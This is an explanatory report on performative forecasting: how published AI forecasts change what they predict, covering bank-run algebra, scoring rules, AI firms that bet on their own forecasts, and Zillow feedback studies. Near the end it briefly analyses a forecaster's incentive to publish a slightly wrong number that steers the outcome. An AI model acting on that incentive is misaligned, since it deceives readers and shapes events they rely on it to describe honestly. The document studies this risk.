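# AI systems that publish forecasts and trade on them: how they should be trained, tested and overseen

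## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

A performative forecast is a forecast whose publication or use changes the probability of the event it describes. Weather forecasts are not performative, since publishing them does not change the weather. Forecasts about people often are, because people read them and act in response. This has become a practical issue for AI because AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions, and some of the firms that run these systems bet on the events they forecast.

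Suppose a widely trusted AI system publishes a 30% chance of a run on a particular bank this month. The bank's loans are sound, but like any bank, it holds too little cash to repay all its depositors at once. Some depositors see the forecast, decide the risk of losing access to their savings is too high, and withdraw their money. Their withdrawals drain the bank's cash, other customers notice, and the chance of a run rises above 30%. If the system had published 2%, many of them would have left their money in the bank.

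That forecast is self-fulfilling because a higher published number makes the event more likely. When a forecast is self-defeating (also called "self-negating"), a higher published number makes the event less likely. If the central bank reads the 30% before the depositors do and lends the bank enough cash to meet any withdrawal, the same forecast lowers the chance of a run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each kind. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably return soon, staff arrange preventive care, and the patient stays out of hospital. Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on who reads it and what they can do about it.

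### Three routes of influence

Most simply, a forecast can change what it forecasts when people see the published number and act on it. An unpublished forecast can also do this if someone with power over the outcome uses it. In the standard machine learning example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank estimates that a loan applicant has an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

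Trading is another way a forecast can change what it forecasts. A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out, usually one dollar, if an event happens, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% probability. A forecaster who buys many of these contracts pushes the price up, and journalists and investors who look at the new price then unknowingly read the buyer's forecast. The purchase also gives the buyer a position, a holding that gains or loses value depending on the outcome, and therefore a reason to prefer one outcome.

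Developers keep a forecasting model current by retraining it on recent outcomes, which its earlier forecasts may have helped to cause. When the bank-run system's forecasts frighten depositors into runs, its developer adds those runs to the training data. The new model then assigns higher probabilities of a run to similar banks, and depositors react to those forecasts too. The hospital that predicts readmissions could have the opposite problem. Preventive care keeps high-risk patients from returning, so the new data make them look safe. A model trained on those data would stop flagging them, and if staff then dropped the extra care, readmissions would rise again.

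Readers' actions and the system's trades change the event being forecast, and retraining carries that change into later forecasts. A developer can easily miss this, because new data show only that an old relationship no longer holds, not why. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous shifts, which have outside causes such as an ageing population, from endogenous shifts, which the model's own use causes. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know how people used the forecasts, which a table of outcomes does not record.

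### The bank run in numbers

The bank and its depositors, reduced to one line of algebra, make a convenient running example. Let p be the published probability of a run and q(p) the real probability once people have read p. Suppose that

q(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p

Economists call such a rule a response function. Machine-learning researchers call the general version a distribution map, because using a model can change the whole distribution of the data, not just one probability.

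| Published forecast p | Real probability q(p) | Forecast minus reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The slope of the line, 0.2, is the feedback strength. Each extra ten percentage points in the forecast add two percentage points to the real chance of a run. The slope is zero when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with the weather. It is negative when the forecast is self-defeating, for example because a higher published number makes the central bank more likely to step in. In this example, only a forecast of 0.375 is still correct once its own influence is included. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

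With the same numbers, the system publishes a run probability of 0.30 for each of many similar banks, and 36% of them suffer runs. After its developer retrains it on that record, it publishes 0.36, and the share rises to 37.2%. Whether the forecasts settle down with repeated retraining depends on the feedback strength.

Perdomo and colleagues use the same straight-line form for a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. With a base bias of 0.1 against heads and a feedback strength of 0.2, the chance of heads follows exactly the rule above. Real responses are surely less regular. Depositors may ignore every forecast up to 20% and panic at 25%. The rule also assumes that the same forecast always draws the same response, although people who have lived through one false alarm may ignore the next. q(0) = 0.30 is the chance of a run after a published forecast of zero, which may differ from the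 chance if the system had published nothing. Most importantly, the forecaster does not normally know the response function and has to learn it from what happens after publication.

### Grading a forecast

Developers need a way to grade probabilities, and the usual one is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.49 if the run happens and 0.09 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, scored 0.02 just before its markets closed and around 0.09 three months earlier, according to Kalshi's own researchers in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*.

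The attraction of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. Take an event whose real probability is 0.30 whatever anyone publishes. A forecaster who states 0.30 can expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Stating 0.50 gives 0.25, and so does stating 0.10. In general,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

where the first term measures how uncertain the event is and the second is the penalty for stating anything other than the real probability. With q fixed, the forecaster can do nothing about the first term and does best to set p equal to q. A scoring rule with this property is a proper scoring rule.

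The guarantee holds only if publishing the forecast doesn't change q. In the running example, an honest forecaster who believes the probability is 0.30, and overlooks how depositors will react, publishes 0.30. Publication raises the real probability to 0.36, and the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.234. The mismatch between 0.30 and 0.36 accounts for only 0.0036 of that change. The other 0.0204 arises because publication has made the event itself harder to predict. A forecaster whose numbers move events therefore has some influence over both the event's uncertainty and the mismatch, but the proof that honest forecasts score best covers only the mismatch.

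### From Morgenstern to machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an argument from the 1928 thesis of Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. He held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible.

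The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. His main example was a bank run, in which a rumour of insolvency ruins a solvent bank. Merton's prophecy starts as a false belief and becomes true, but a performative forecast can be right from the moment of publication, as the forecast of 0.375 is in the running example. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, made the general point, against Morgenstern, that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after people have read it. Simon had elections in mind, where a forecast may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog.

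Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, later found a case in which people traded on a model's numbers. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and in 1973 economists published a formula, the Black–Scholes model, for what an option ought to cost. Prices in Chicago fitted it poorly at first. Traders then began carrying sheets of prices calculated from the formula and trading on them, and market prices moved towards the model's. After the 1987 crash, prices fitted the model poorly again. MacKenzie called the formula's effect on prices performativity, a term derived from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, such as make a promise.

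Perdomo, Zrnic and their co-authors introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They let the source depend on the model in use, and asked what happens when developers retrain repeatedly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that earlier economists studied one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a lender's or a video platform's model makes a separate prediction for each person. An AI system that publishes the chance of a bank run issues one public number about a shared event, as Morgenstern's forecaster did, but its developer can retrain it like any other machine learning model.

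### AI forecasters with money at stake

The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters dates from July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's public test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions. Its questions come partly from data series such as share prices and partly from prediction markets. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on the market questions, which no named AI entrant had done before. The institute's earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the gap at 0.017 Brier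 points and projected parity in November.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by October the best specialised AI scored 68.8 on the institute's index, almost level with the typical superforecaster at 68.9 and ahead of ordinary people at 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

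Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are compared with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. That exercise used different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges this weakness, but a contest with live opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

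In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) notes that ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price on market questions. Dominus finds that none of them, human or AI, reliably beat that price. An AI forecast on such a question may partly repeat the market price, in which case readers who take it as independent confirmation of the price will count the same evidence twice.

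FutureSearch, a company founded in 2023, already sells AI forecasts and bets on them. According to FutureSearch, its system scans about 3,500 open events on Kalshi and removes markets in which a bettor could influence the outcome, including "self-fulfilling bets". It then sends six AI agents to research each remaining question, takes the median of three model forecasts, and ranks the questions by how far that median is from the market price. The screening addresses the influence of other bettors, but the procedure FutureSearch describes has no step for the effect of its own published forecasts. One of the six agents also looks up current prediction market prices, so a price that FutureSearch's trades had moved could influence its next forecast.

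The company's trading results are mixed. FutureSearch (2026) reported that by August 2026 it had gained 49.8% since February in a simulated Kalshi portfolio and 5.9% since June in a real-money account, but had lost 19.6% in a simulated portfolio on Polymarket, a rival exchange. A simulated share portfolio had returned 27.5% in a year, before trading costs, against 23.5% for the S&P 500 index. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, told interviewers in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that profitability "fluctuates wildly" on so few trades. The company's practice of listing its forecasts beside its holdings is more telling than its returns. In August it listed a 29% chance that Benjamin Netanyahu would leave office in 2026, a market price of 45%, and 7,854 contracts that pay out if he stays.

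Preseen, a competitor, makes a much larger claim. Its founder told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder is the only source for this figure, and did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. Preseen also publishes forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with the company, links to one on whether the Nasdaq share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. This is the closest that current practice comes to publishing the chance of a bank run.

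Since September 2026, customers of Public, a New York investing app, have been able to set AI agents to trade on Kalshi. The AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before the agent can act (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). These agents don't publish forecasts, but they can use Kalshi's prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio. A forecaster who moved a price on Kalshi could therefore set off orders in other markets without persuading any human reader.

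One company therefore already both publishes forecasts and trades on them. Retraining on the results is harder to document. FutureSearch's description of its Kalshi system includes no training step, and the system forecasts with general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic. But each new generation of those models is trained on newer text, which may well include published forecasts and the events that followed. No one appears to have measured whether a forecast from these firms has changed an event.

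A forecaster that wanted to allow for its own influence would have to make a conditional forecast of how likely the event is if it publishes the probability p. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. It also reports that in November 2026 experts still placed AI systems below the top superforecasters.

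## How far do people and prices follow automated estimates?

The best measurements of how far people follow a published machine estimate come from house prices. Zillow, the most popular property website in the United States, publishes an estimate of market value called the Zestimate, which covered 104 million homes in 2022. The Zestimate appears just below the asking price on a home's page, and Zillow uses asking and sale prices to calculate it, so house prices and Zestimates can influence each other.

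The useful quantity is the feedback strength, which here means the percentage by which a price rises when the Zestimate rises by 1%. At a strength of 1, prices would change by the same percentage as the Zestimate.

To measure how much Zestimates, Zillow's automated estimates of home values, affect sale prices, a researcher needs cases in which the Zestimate changed but the home did not. Homes with high Zestimates sell for more mainly because they are better homes, so a simple comparison of homes cannot isolate the effect. An extra bathroom, for example, raises the Zestimate, the seller's asking price and the amount buyers will pay.

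### Zillow's updates as a natural experiment

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, found such cases in Zillow's software updates. They collected the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow revised its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and ordinary users could not foresee the changes. Each revision quickly shifted the Zestimates of most homes, although the homes had not changed.

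Suppose a revision puts a higher value on garages. A home with a garage listed just after the revision will then have a higher Zestimate than a similar home listed just before. If the owner of the later listing also asks for more, the Zestimate is the likely reason. Fu and colleagues applied this logic to dozens of features at once. Their method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of a Zestimate's movement that the revision and the home's listed features can predict.

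The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not start to value garages more just when Zillow did. That is easy to believe over a few weeks but harder over a year, because tastes and seasons change.

Across 17,364 homes listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, the effect was 0.579%. By these figures, the owner of a $400,000 home whose Zestimate is 10% too high would ask $23,000 to $29,000 too much.

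Buyers seem to respond far less than sellers. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. The researchers in effect compared similar homes with the same asking price, one of which showed a higher Zestimate once it was on the market. This comparison excludes any influence the Zestimate had already had on the asking price, whereas the 0.733% measures the seller's whole response to the Zestimate. The total effect on sale prices is probably larger than 0.081%, because negotiations start from the asking price.

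The 0.081% is also much less certain. Texas does not require public disclosure of sale prices, so the estimate excludes Austin and rests on only 1,059 sales. Its margin of error extends from almost zero to about 0.16%. Without the June update, the estimate falls to 0.054% and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

### A second study of the same cities

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used Zillow's updates. When Zillow changes its algorithm, it sometimes recalculates its past estimates too. One Boston home's Zestimate for 1 January 2020 was $122,000, but a month later Zillow's website showed $148,000 for that date. Malik and Manzoor treated the difference between the original and recalculated estimates as the error in what buyers and sellers had seen at the time.

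They then matched homes whose Zestimates had been too high by an average of 7.1% with similar homes whose Zestimates had been too low by the same amount. The first group sold for 2.22% more. Dividing 2.22 by the 14.2-point gap gives a reliance of about 15%, so an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate adds about $1,500 to the sale price. Malik and Manzoor estimate that reliance was about 50% for homes worth around $50,000 and 10% for homes worth around $500,000. They suggest that cheaper homes are more standardised and that their buyers and sellers may rely more on the Zestimate.

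Their other results allow a direct comparison with Fu and colleagues.

| Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate | Fu and colleagues | Malik and Manzoor |
|---|---|---|
| On the asking price | 0.733% | about 0.10% |
| On the sale price, asking price held fixed | 0.081% | about 0.085% |
| On the sale price, in total | no estimate | about 0.155% |

The two studies' estimates are almost identical for buyers but differ by a factor of seven for sellers. Part of the gap probably comes from their methods. Fu and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because it falls when they narrow the window around each update, as it would if the wider window included some real change in tastes. Malik and Manzoor's estimate would be too low if Zillow used later asking or sale prices when it recalculated old Zestimates, because their comparison would then mistake some of the Zestimate's influence for the home's real value.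 They state as an assumption that this did not happen. The true response of sellers may well lie between the two figures.

The dissertation *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* describes what happens when sellers follow an inflated Zestimate and buyers follow it only partly. The sellers ask too much, later cut the price by 2%, and sell about three days late. They still get more than owners of similar homes with Zestimates that are too low, but they are more likely to withdraw the home. The evidence on delays is mixed. Malik and Manzoor found that overvalued homes sold about four days sooner, and Fu and colleagues found no clear effect.

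People also seem to rely on the Zestimate more when they have trouble judging a home themselves. *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) found this pattern in 120,482 sales between 2017 and 2019.

### Why a single error fades

If sellers base their asking prices on Zestimates, and Zestimates are based on asking prices, an error could in principle persist indefinitely. Whether it does depends on how strongly each responds to the other. Suppose that every Zestimate in a neighbourhood is 10% too high, that asking prices rise 0.733% for each 1% rise in the Zestimate, and that the algorithm sets each new Zestimate equal to the asking price. Asking prices, and so the next Zestimates, are then 7.3% too high. In the following round they are 5.4% too high, and after ten rounds the error is below 0.5%. The error would grow only if the two responses multiplied to more than one.

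Fu and colleagues simulated this process for 10,000 similar homes, using the strengths they had measured. Each week a few homes came on the market, and the algorithm set the Zestimates of unlisted homes to the average of recent asking and sale prices. In week 21 the researchers raised all Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking prices jumped, sale prices rose by less, and both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. Random errors in the Zestimates of individual homes cancelled out in the averaging, so only an error shared by the whole market had any lasting effect. Zillow appears to hide some Zestimates that are far from the asking price, and adding this practice to the simulation made errors fade faster.

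The simulation probably understates how far an error spreads. Its formula for the sale price includes the Zestimate but not the asking price, so it treats 0.081 as the Zestimate's whole effect on sale prices. A 20% error then raises them by only about 2%. In the study's data, homes with 1% higher asking prices sold for 0.939% more. That is a correlation, but if sale prices really followed asking prices so closely, the same error would raise them by about 16%. The error would still shrink with each round, but more slowly. The omission matters more for the paper's remark that "Zestimate's ability to manipulate the market seems low", which is hard to defend if the Zestimate affects sale prices mainly through asking prices.

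Fu and colleagues also ran a test outside the simulation, using the Covid-19 emergency that the US president declared in March 2020. Some homes were already on the market by then, with their asking prices set. In some postal districts, these homes sold for more relative to the asking price than their features and the 2019 data would predict, and in others they sold for less. The researchers treated the difference as a random shock to the district. If the feedback loop made such shocks last, the districts where homes had sold for more than predicted should have stayed ahead of the others.

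Prices followed the estimates for only a few months. In May and June 2020, newly listed homes in the lucky districts sold for about 5% more than comparable homes in the unlucky ones. Asking prices were still about 5% higher in July and August. From September, none of the price gaps was distinguishable from zero.

Local shocks therefore faded in a market where everyone could see Zestimates. But the researchers had no comparison market without Zestimates, so they could not tell whether the loop slowed the recovery. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a lasting gap of a few per cent.

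Malik and Manzoor's data also suggest that errors fade. They found that when the sale prices of comparable homes rose by 1%, the Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%. Multiplying that rise by a reliance of 15% implies that an error shared by a whole neighbourhood would shrink by almost nine-tenths in each round. They accept that individual errors fade, but are concerned about the accuracy figure that Zillow publishes alongside its estimates.

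### How retraining can make an algorithm overconfident

Zillow measures its error by comparing Zestimates with later sale prices. But buyers and sellers have seen the Zestimate, and the sale price has moved towards it, so the algorithm looks more accurate than it is. Suppose people put a weight α on the Zestimate and 1 − α on their own judgement. In Malik and Manzoor's model, to a close approximation,

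measured error = (1 − α) × the error if nobody had seen the Zestimate

A weight of 0.15 makes the error look 15% smaller, and a weight of 0.5 makes it look half as large. The same happens in the bank-run example. A forecast of 0.50 is 0.125 above the fixed point of 0.375 but only 0.10 above the real probability, because a feedback strength of 0.2 makes the error look a fifth smaller.

People in the model then react to the flattering figure. They weigh the Zestimate against their own judgement according to how accurate each appears to be:

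α = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (measured error)²)

Malik and Manzoor give an example with million-dollar homes. People's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, and the platform measures the algorithm's error as $20,000 before it publishes any estimates. The first rows below follow from the two formulas.

| Stage | Weight on the Zestimate | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $20,000 |
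| Round 1 | 0.20 | $16,000 |
| Round 2 | 0.28 | $14,400 |
| Round 3 | 0.33 | $13,500 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | $10,000 |

In the example, the measured error halves while the algorithm's true error remains about $18,700. People's trust in the algorithm makes it look accurate, which leads them to trust it more.

This is the mild case, because by the same formulas people come to rely completely on the algorithm unless its measured error before publication is at least twice their own. People give more weight at the outset to an algorithm that starts with an error of $14,100, and that weight rises to 1. A better algorithm can therefore lead to a worse outcome. Once the weight reaches 1, sale prices equal Zestimates, the measured error is zero, and each new Zestimate is an average of old ones. Buyers' tastes keep changing, but sale prices no longer reflect this, so they drift away from what buyers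 would otherwise have paid. Prices need not rise or fall overall, since some homes sell for too much and others for too little.

Malik and Manzoor also claim that reliance increases the algorithm's true error, but their derivation of this claim appears to contain a sign error. With the sign corrected, the relevant term falls as reliance rises. The effect is small either way, and the result about overconfidence does not depend on it.

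### What the disagreement turns on

Both research teams expect the effect of a single wrong estimate to fade. Fu and colleagues keep the responses of buyers and sellers constant throughout their simulation, whereas in Malik and Manzoor's model, people rely more on the Zestimate whenever its reported error falls. Malik and Manzoor also assume that everyone uses the Zestimate, that nobody suspects the reported error is too low, and that Zillow never corrects it. Relaxing any of these assumptions weakens the spiral. People who understood the problem would trust the Zestimate less, although the reported error could still be too low.

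Malik and Manzoor tested the model's two building blocks, that prices respond to Zestimates and that Zestimates respond to recent sales. They also found that reliance on Zestimates varies with the width of the price range Zillow displays around each estimate, which gives some support to the idea that people respond to stated confidence. They did not test the spiral, and they state that their evidence does not confirm the model's mechanism or its findings.

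After Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66% of the home's value. The earlier ranges were probably too narrow, since they widened even as the estimates became more accurate, though Zillow may simply have changed how it calculates them.

The measured reliance of 15% is some evidence against a runaway spiral, because Zillow had already published Zestimates for more than a decade by then. Under the model's formulas, reliance can settle at 15% only if the Zestimate's error is about 2.8 times people's own, or if many people ignore the Zestimate. Neither study tracked reliance over the several years needed to decide between the two studies.

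If sale prices follow the Zestimate at all, they make it look more accurate than it is, even without a feedback spiral. If they move 15% of the way toward it, Zillow's reported median error of 6.9% for homes not on the market would correspond to an error of about 8.1% against prices that the Zestimate had not influenced.

### When following an estimate helps

Following an estimate can be reasonable. Malik and Manzoor illustrate this with a painting worth $100. On their own, people guess between $80 and $120, and after they discuss their guesses, it sells for between $96 and $104. If everyone first sees an accurate estimate of $100 and gives it half the weight, the guesses start between $90 and $110, and people agree sooner. If the estimate is $110, the guesses centre on $105, and discussion can't remove the extra $5, because everyone has made the same error. A public estimate therefore reduces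 individual errors, which would partly cancel out anyway, but part of any error in the estimate stays in the price.

The Zestimate seems to do more good than harm. In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 4,027 Pittsburgh properties listed between February and October 2019. They built a structural model (a set of equations for how buyers and sellers make decisions), fitted it to real sales, and used it to calculate what would have happened without Zestimates.

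Zillow's Zestimate raised buyers' surplus (the most a buyer would have paid minus the actual price) by 5.4% and sellers' profits by 4.2%, according to Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, a summary from the university where three of the study's authors work. *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a later release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives 5.94% for buyers and 4.36% for sellers.

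Buyers and sellers can both gain because the Zestimate changes who buys the home as well as the price. A seller who is unsure what a home is worth may accept an early offer that is too low. With a better idea of its value, the seller can wait for someone who really wants it, and that buyer may gain from the purchase even at a higher price. According to INFORMS, buyers' surplus rose for 73% of the properties with Zestimates that were too high, and sellers' profits rose for 44% of those with Zestimates that were too low.

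The gains were largest in poor neighbourhoods, although Zestimates are less accurate there. Rotman Insights Hub's *How AI is making housing markets fairer* reports that buyers' surplus rose by 9.09% in poor neighbourhoods and 7.26% in rich ones, while sellers' profits rose by 4.78% and 4.21% respectively. Good information about a home's value is scarcer in poor neighbourhoods, so even a rough estimate helps more there.

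All these gains come from comparing the real market with a calculated one. The model assumes that the Zestimate is right on average, and Miller notes that it leaves out bidding wars and buyers who compare several homes at once. Overconfidence in the estimate would also reduce the benefit, because an estimate helps most when people weight it according to its accuracy.

### Estimates that only the buyer sees

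Prices can follow an algorithm even when its estimates are private. In *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, Raymond (2025) studied counties in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas that moved their housing records from paper to databases at different times. Once the records were digital, investors who used algorithms to value homes entered these markets and came to account for about 2% of all sales.

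Before digitisation, homes with minority owners sold for 5.8% less than similar nearby homes with white owners, and afterwards the gap was 3.2%. The algorithmic investors bought a disproportionate share of these homes, but too few to explain the change by themselves. Most of the change came from ordinary home buyers, for whom the gap fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. Raymond's evidence suggests that they paid more mainly because they had to compete with the investors. If somebody trades on an automated estimate, it can therefore change what other people pay, even if they never see it.

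AI tools can also affect prices by changing how people search. *AI Copilots in Real Estate*, a 2026 study of the Chinese property market, links AI assistants to faster sales and higher prices. The price effect came mainly from the buyers' side, and buyers with more exposure to the tools visited fewer homes. The study reports an association and covers tools that do more than display a number, so it does not contradict the finding that American sellers follow the Zestimate more than buyers do.

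### From houses to liquid markets

Automated estimates are unusually likely to influence prices when the asset is a house. Malik and Manzoor contrast a home, which is sold a few times in many years, with a share in IBM, which is identical to millions of others and trades every day. Anyone who doubts an estimate of the share's value can look up its current price.

Malik and Manzoor say their results should apply to other markets that share three features with housing. Similar items have similar values, so it makes sense to train an algorithm on past sales. Most people trade too rarely to learn how the algorithm goes wrong. Buyers and sellers have to guess what others would pay, and no independent "true" price exists to correct them. They suggest crowdfunding, peer-to-peer lending and art auctions as examples.

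A busy prediction market lacks most of these features. Regular traders can compare many past forecasts with what happened, and those who think a price is too high can bet against it. They also have little reason to follow forecasts that do not reliably beat the market price, and those Dominus examined on ForecastBench did not. A published forecast would therefore probably move the price of a popular contract less than the Zestimate moves house prices. Fu and colleagues caution that people may treat homes differently because so much money is involved.

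Some contracts are more like houses: few people trade them, and they may not pay out for years. A contract on Preseen's forecast of a 65% fall in the Nasdaq before the end of 2030 would be an example. A trader who buys such a contract to sell next month has to guess what other traders will think, and they may not learn whether they were right about the event until long afterwards.

An event may also respond much more strongly to a forecast than the price of a contract on that event does. Depositors resemble home sellers more than professional traders. Few of them have lived through a bank run, and each has to guess what the others will do. The outcome also doesn't necessarily reveal a bad forecast. If a bank-run forecast is too high, the extra runs it causes hide part of the error, whereas the traffic jam that results when Google Maps sends too many drivers down one road makes the error visible.

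## Can a forecast that changes its subject still be accurate?

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can look for a number that will still be right after they read it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Simon showed, contrary to Morgenstern, that at least one such number exists if people's response doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

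For a single probability the proof is short. Consider the gap q(p) − p between the real probability and the published one. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no probability is below 0, and at p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no probability is above 1. If the response function q has no jumps, the gap must be zero somewhere between the two ends, and the forecast at that point is correct. In the running example,

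p = 0.3 + 0.2p, so 0.8p = 0.3 and p = 0.375

The argument also applies to self-defeating forecasts. If a higher forecast makes the central bank more likely to step in, and the response function is q(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, then a forecast of 0.4 is correct because q(0.4) = 0.4. For events with more than two possible outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

If the true probability jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the central bank rescues every bank whose published run probability is above 50%, which prevents a run, and every other bank suffers one. Every forecast is then wrong. Rules with a cutoff are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. In data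 from Wisconsin's public schools, the graduation rate jumps at that level.

Markets may lack a correct forecast for other reasons. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This is a problem for AI forecasters, which normally use as much data as they can get.

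### A bank with three correct forecasts

There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Depositors respond according to

q(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are correct. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the real probability is lower than the forecast, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it is higher.

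Suppose the newspaper covers many such banks and, after each round, replaces its forecast with the share of banks that suffered a run. Its eventual forecast depends on its first one.

| Round | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

Any starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above it leads to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is also correct, but updating moves nearby forecasts further from it because the response function has a slope of about 1.2 there. A forecast that is one point too high becomes about 1.2 points too high in the next round.

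Once the forecasts have settled, both newspapers are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, since 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1 are both 0.09. Nine times as many banks suffer runs in one case as in the other, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer the case with fewer runs.

Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety value in a system that reaches its forecasts by repeated updating, because it does not choose among the correct forecasts to serve a goal. Whoever sets the first forecast then determines which correct forecast the system reaches, and may not know that more than one is possible.

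### Stable and optimal models

A real forecasting model publishes many numbers, and its developer adjusts a set of parameters, written θ, instead of a single p. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or penalty, on one case z. The average loss on the data that the model itself brings about is its performative risk:

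PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Whether both may vary is the difference between the two main definitions in the field:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if, among all θ, it has the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*).
- A model θ* is performatively optimal if, among all θ, it has the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ).

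A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the best score once each candidate has faced its own data. In the running example, with the Brier score as the loss, the stable forecast is the fixed point, 0.375. For the optimum, substituting q = 0.3 + 0.2p into the formula for the expected score gives

PR(p) = 0.6p² − 0.4p + 0.3

which is lowest at p = 0.333. The real probability is then 0.367, so the optimal forecast is slightly wrong, and a forecaster that anticipated its own influence would have a reason to publish it. The reward is tiny here, an expected score of 0.2333 instead of 0.2344.

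Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other possible model would perform after deployment.

Retraining aims at stability, whether or not the developer has this in mind. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation:

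1. The developer deploys the current model, θₜ.
2. People react, and the data now come from D(θₜ).
3. The developer finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, treating them as if they came from a fixed source.
4. That model becomes θₜ₊₁, and the cycle starts again.

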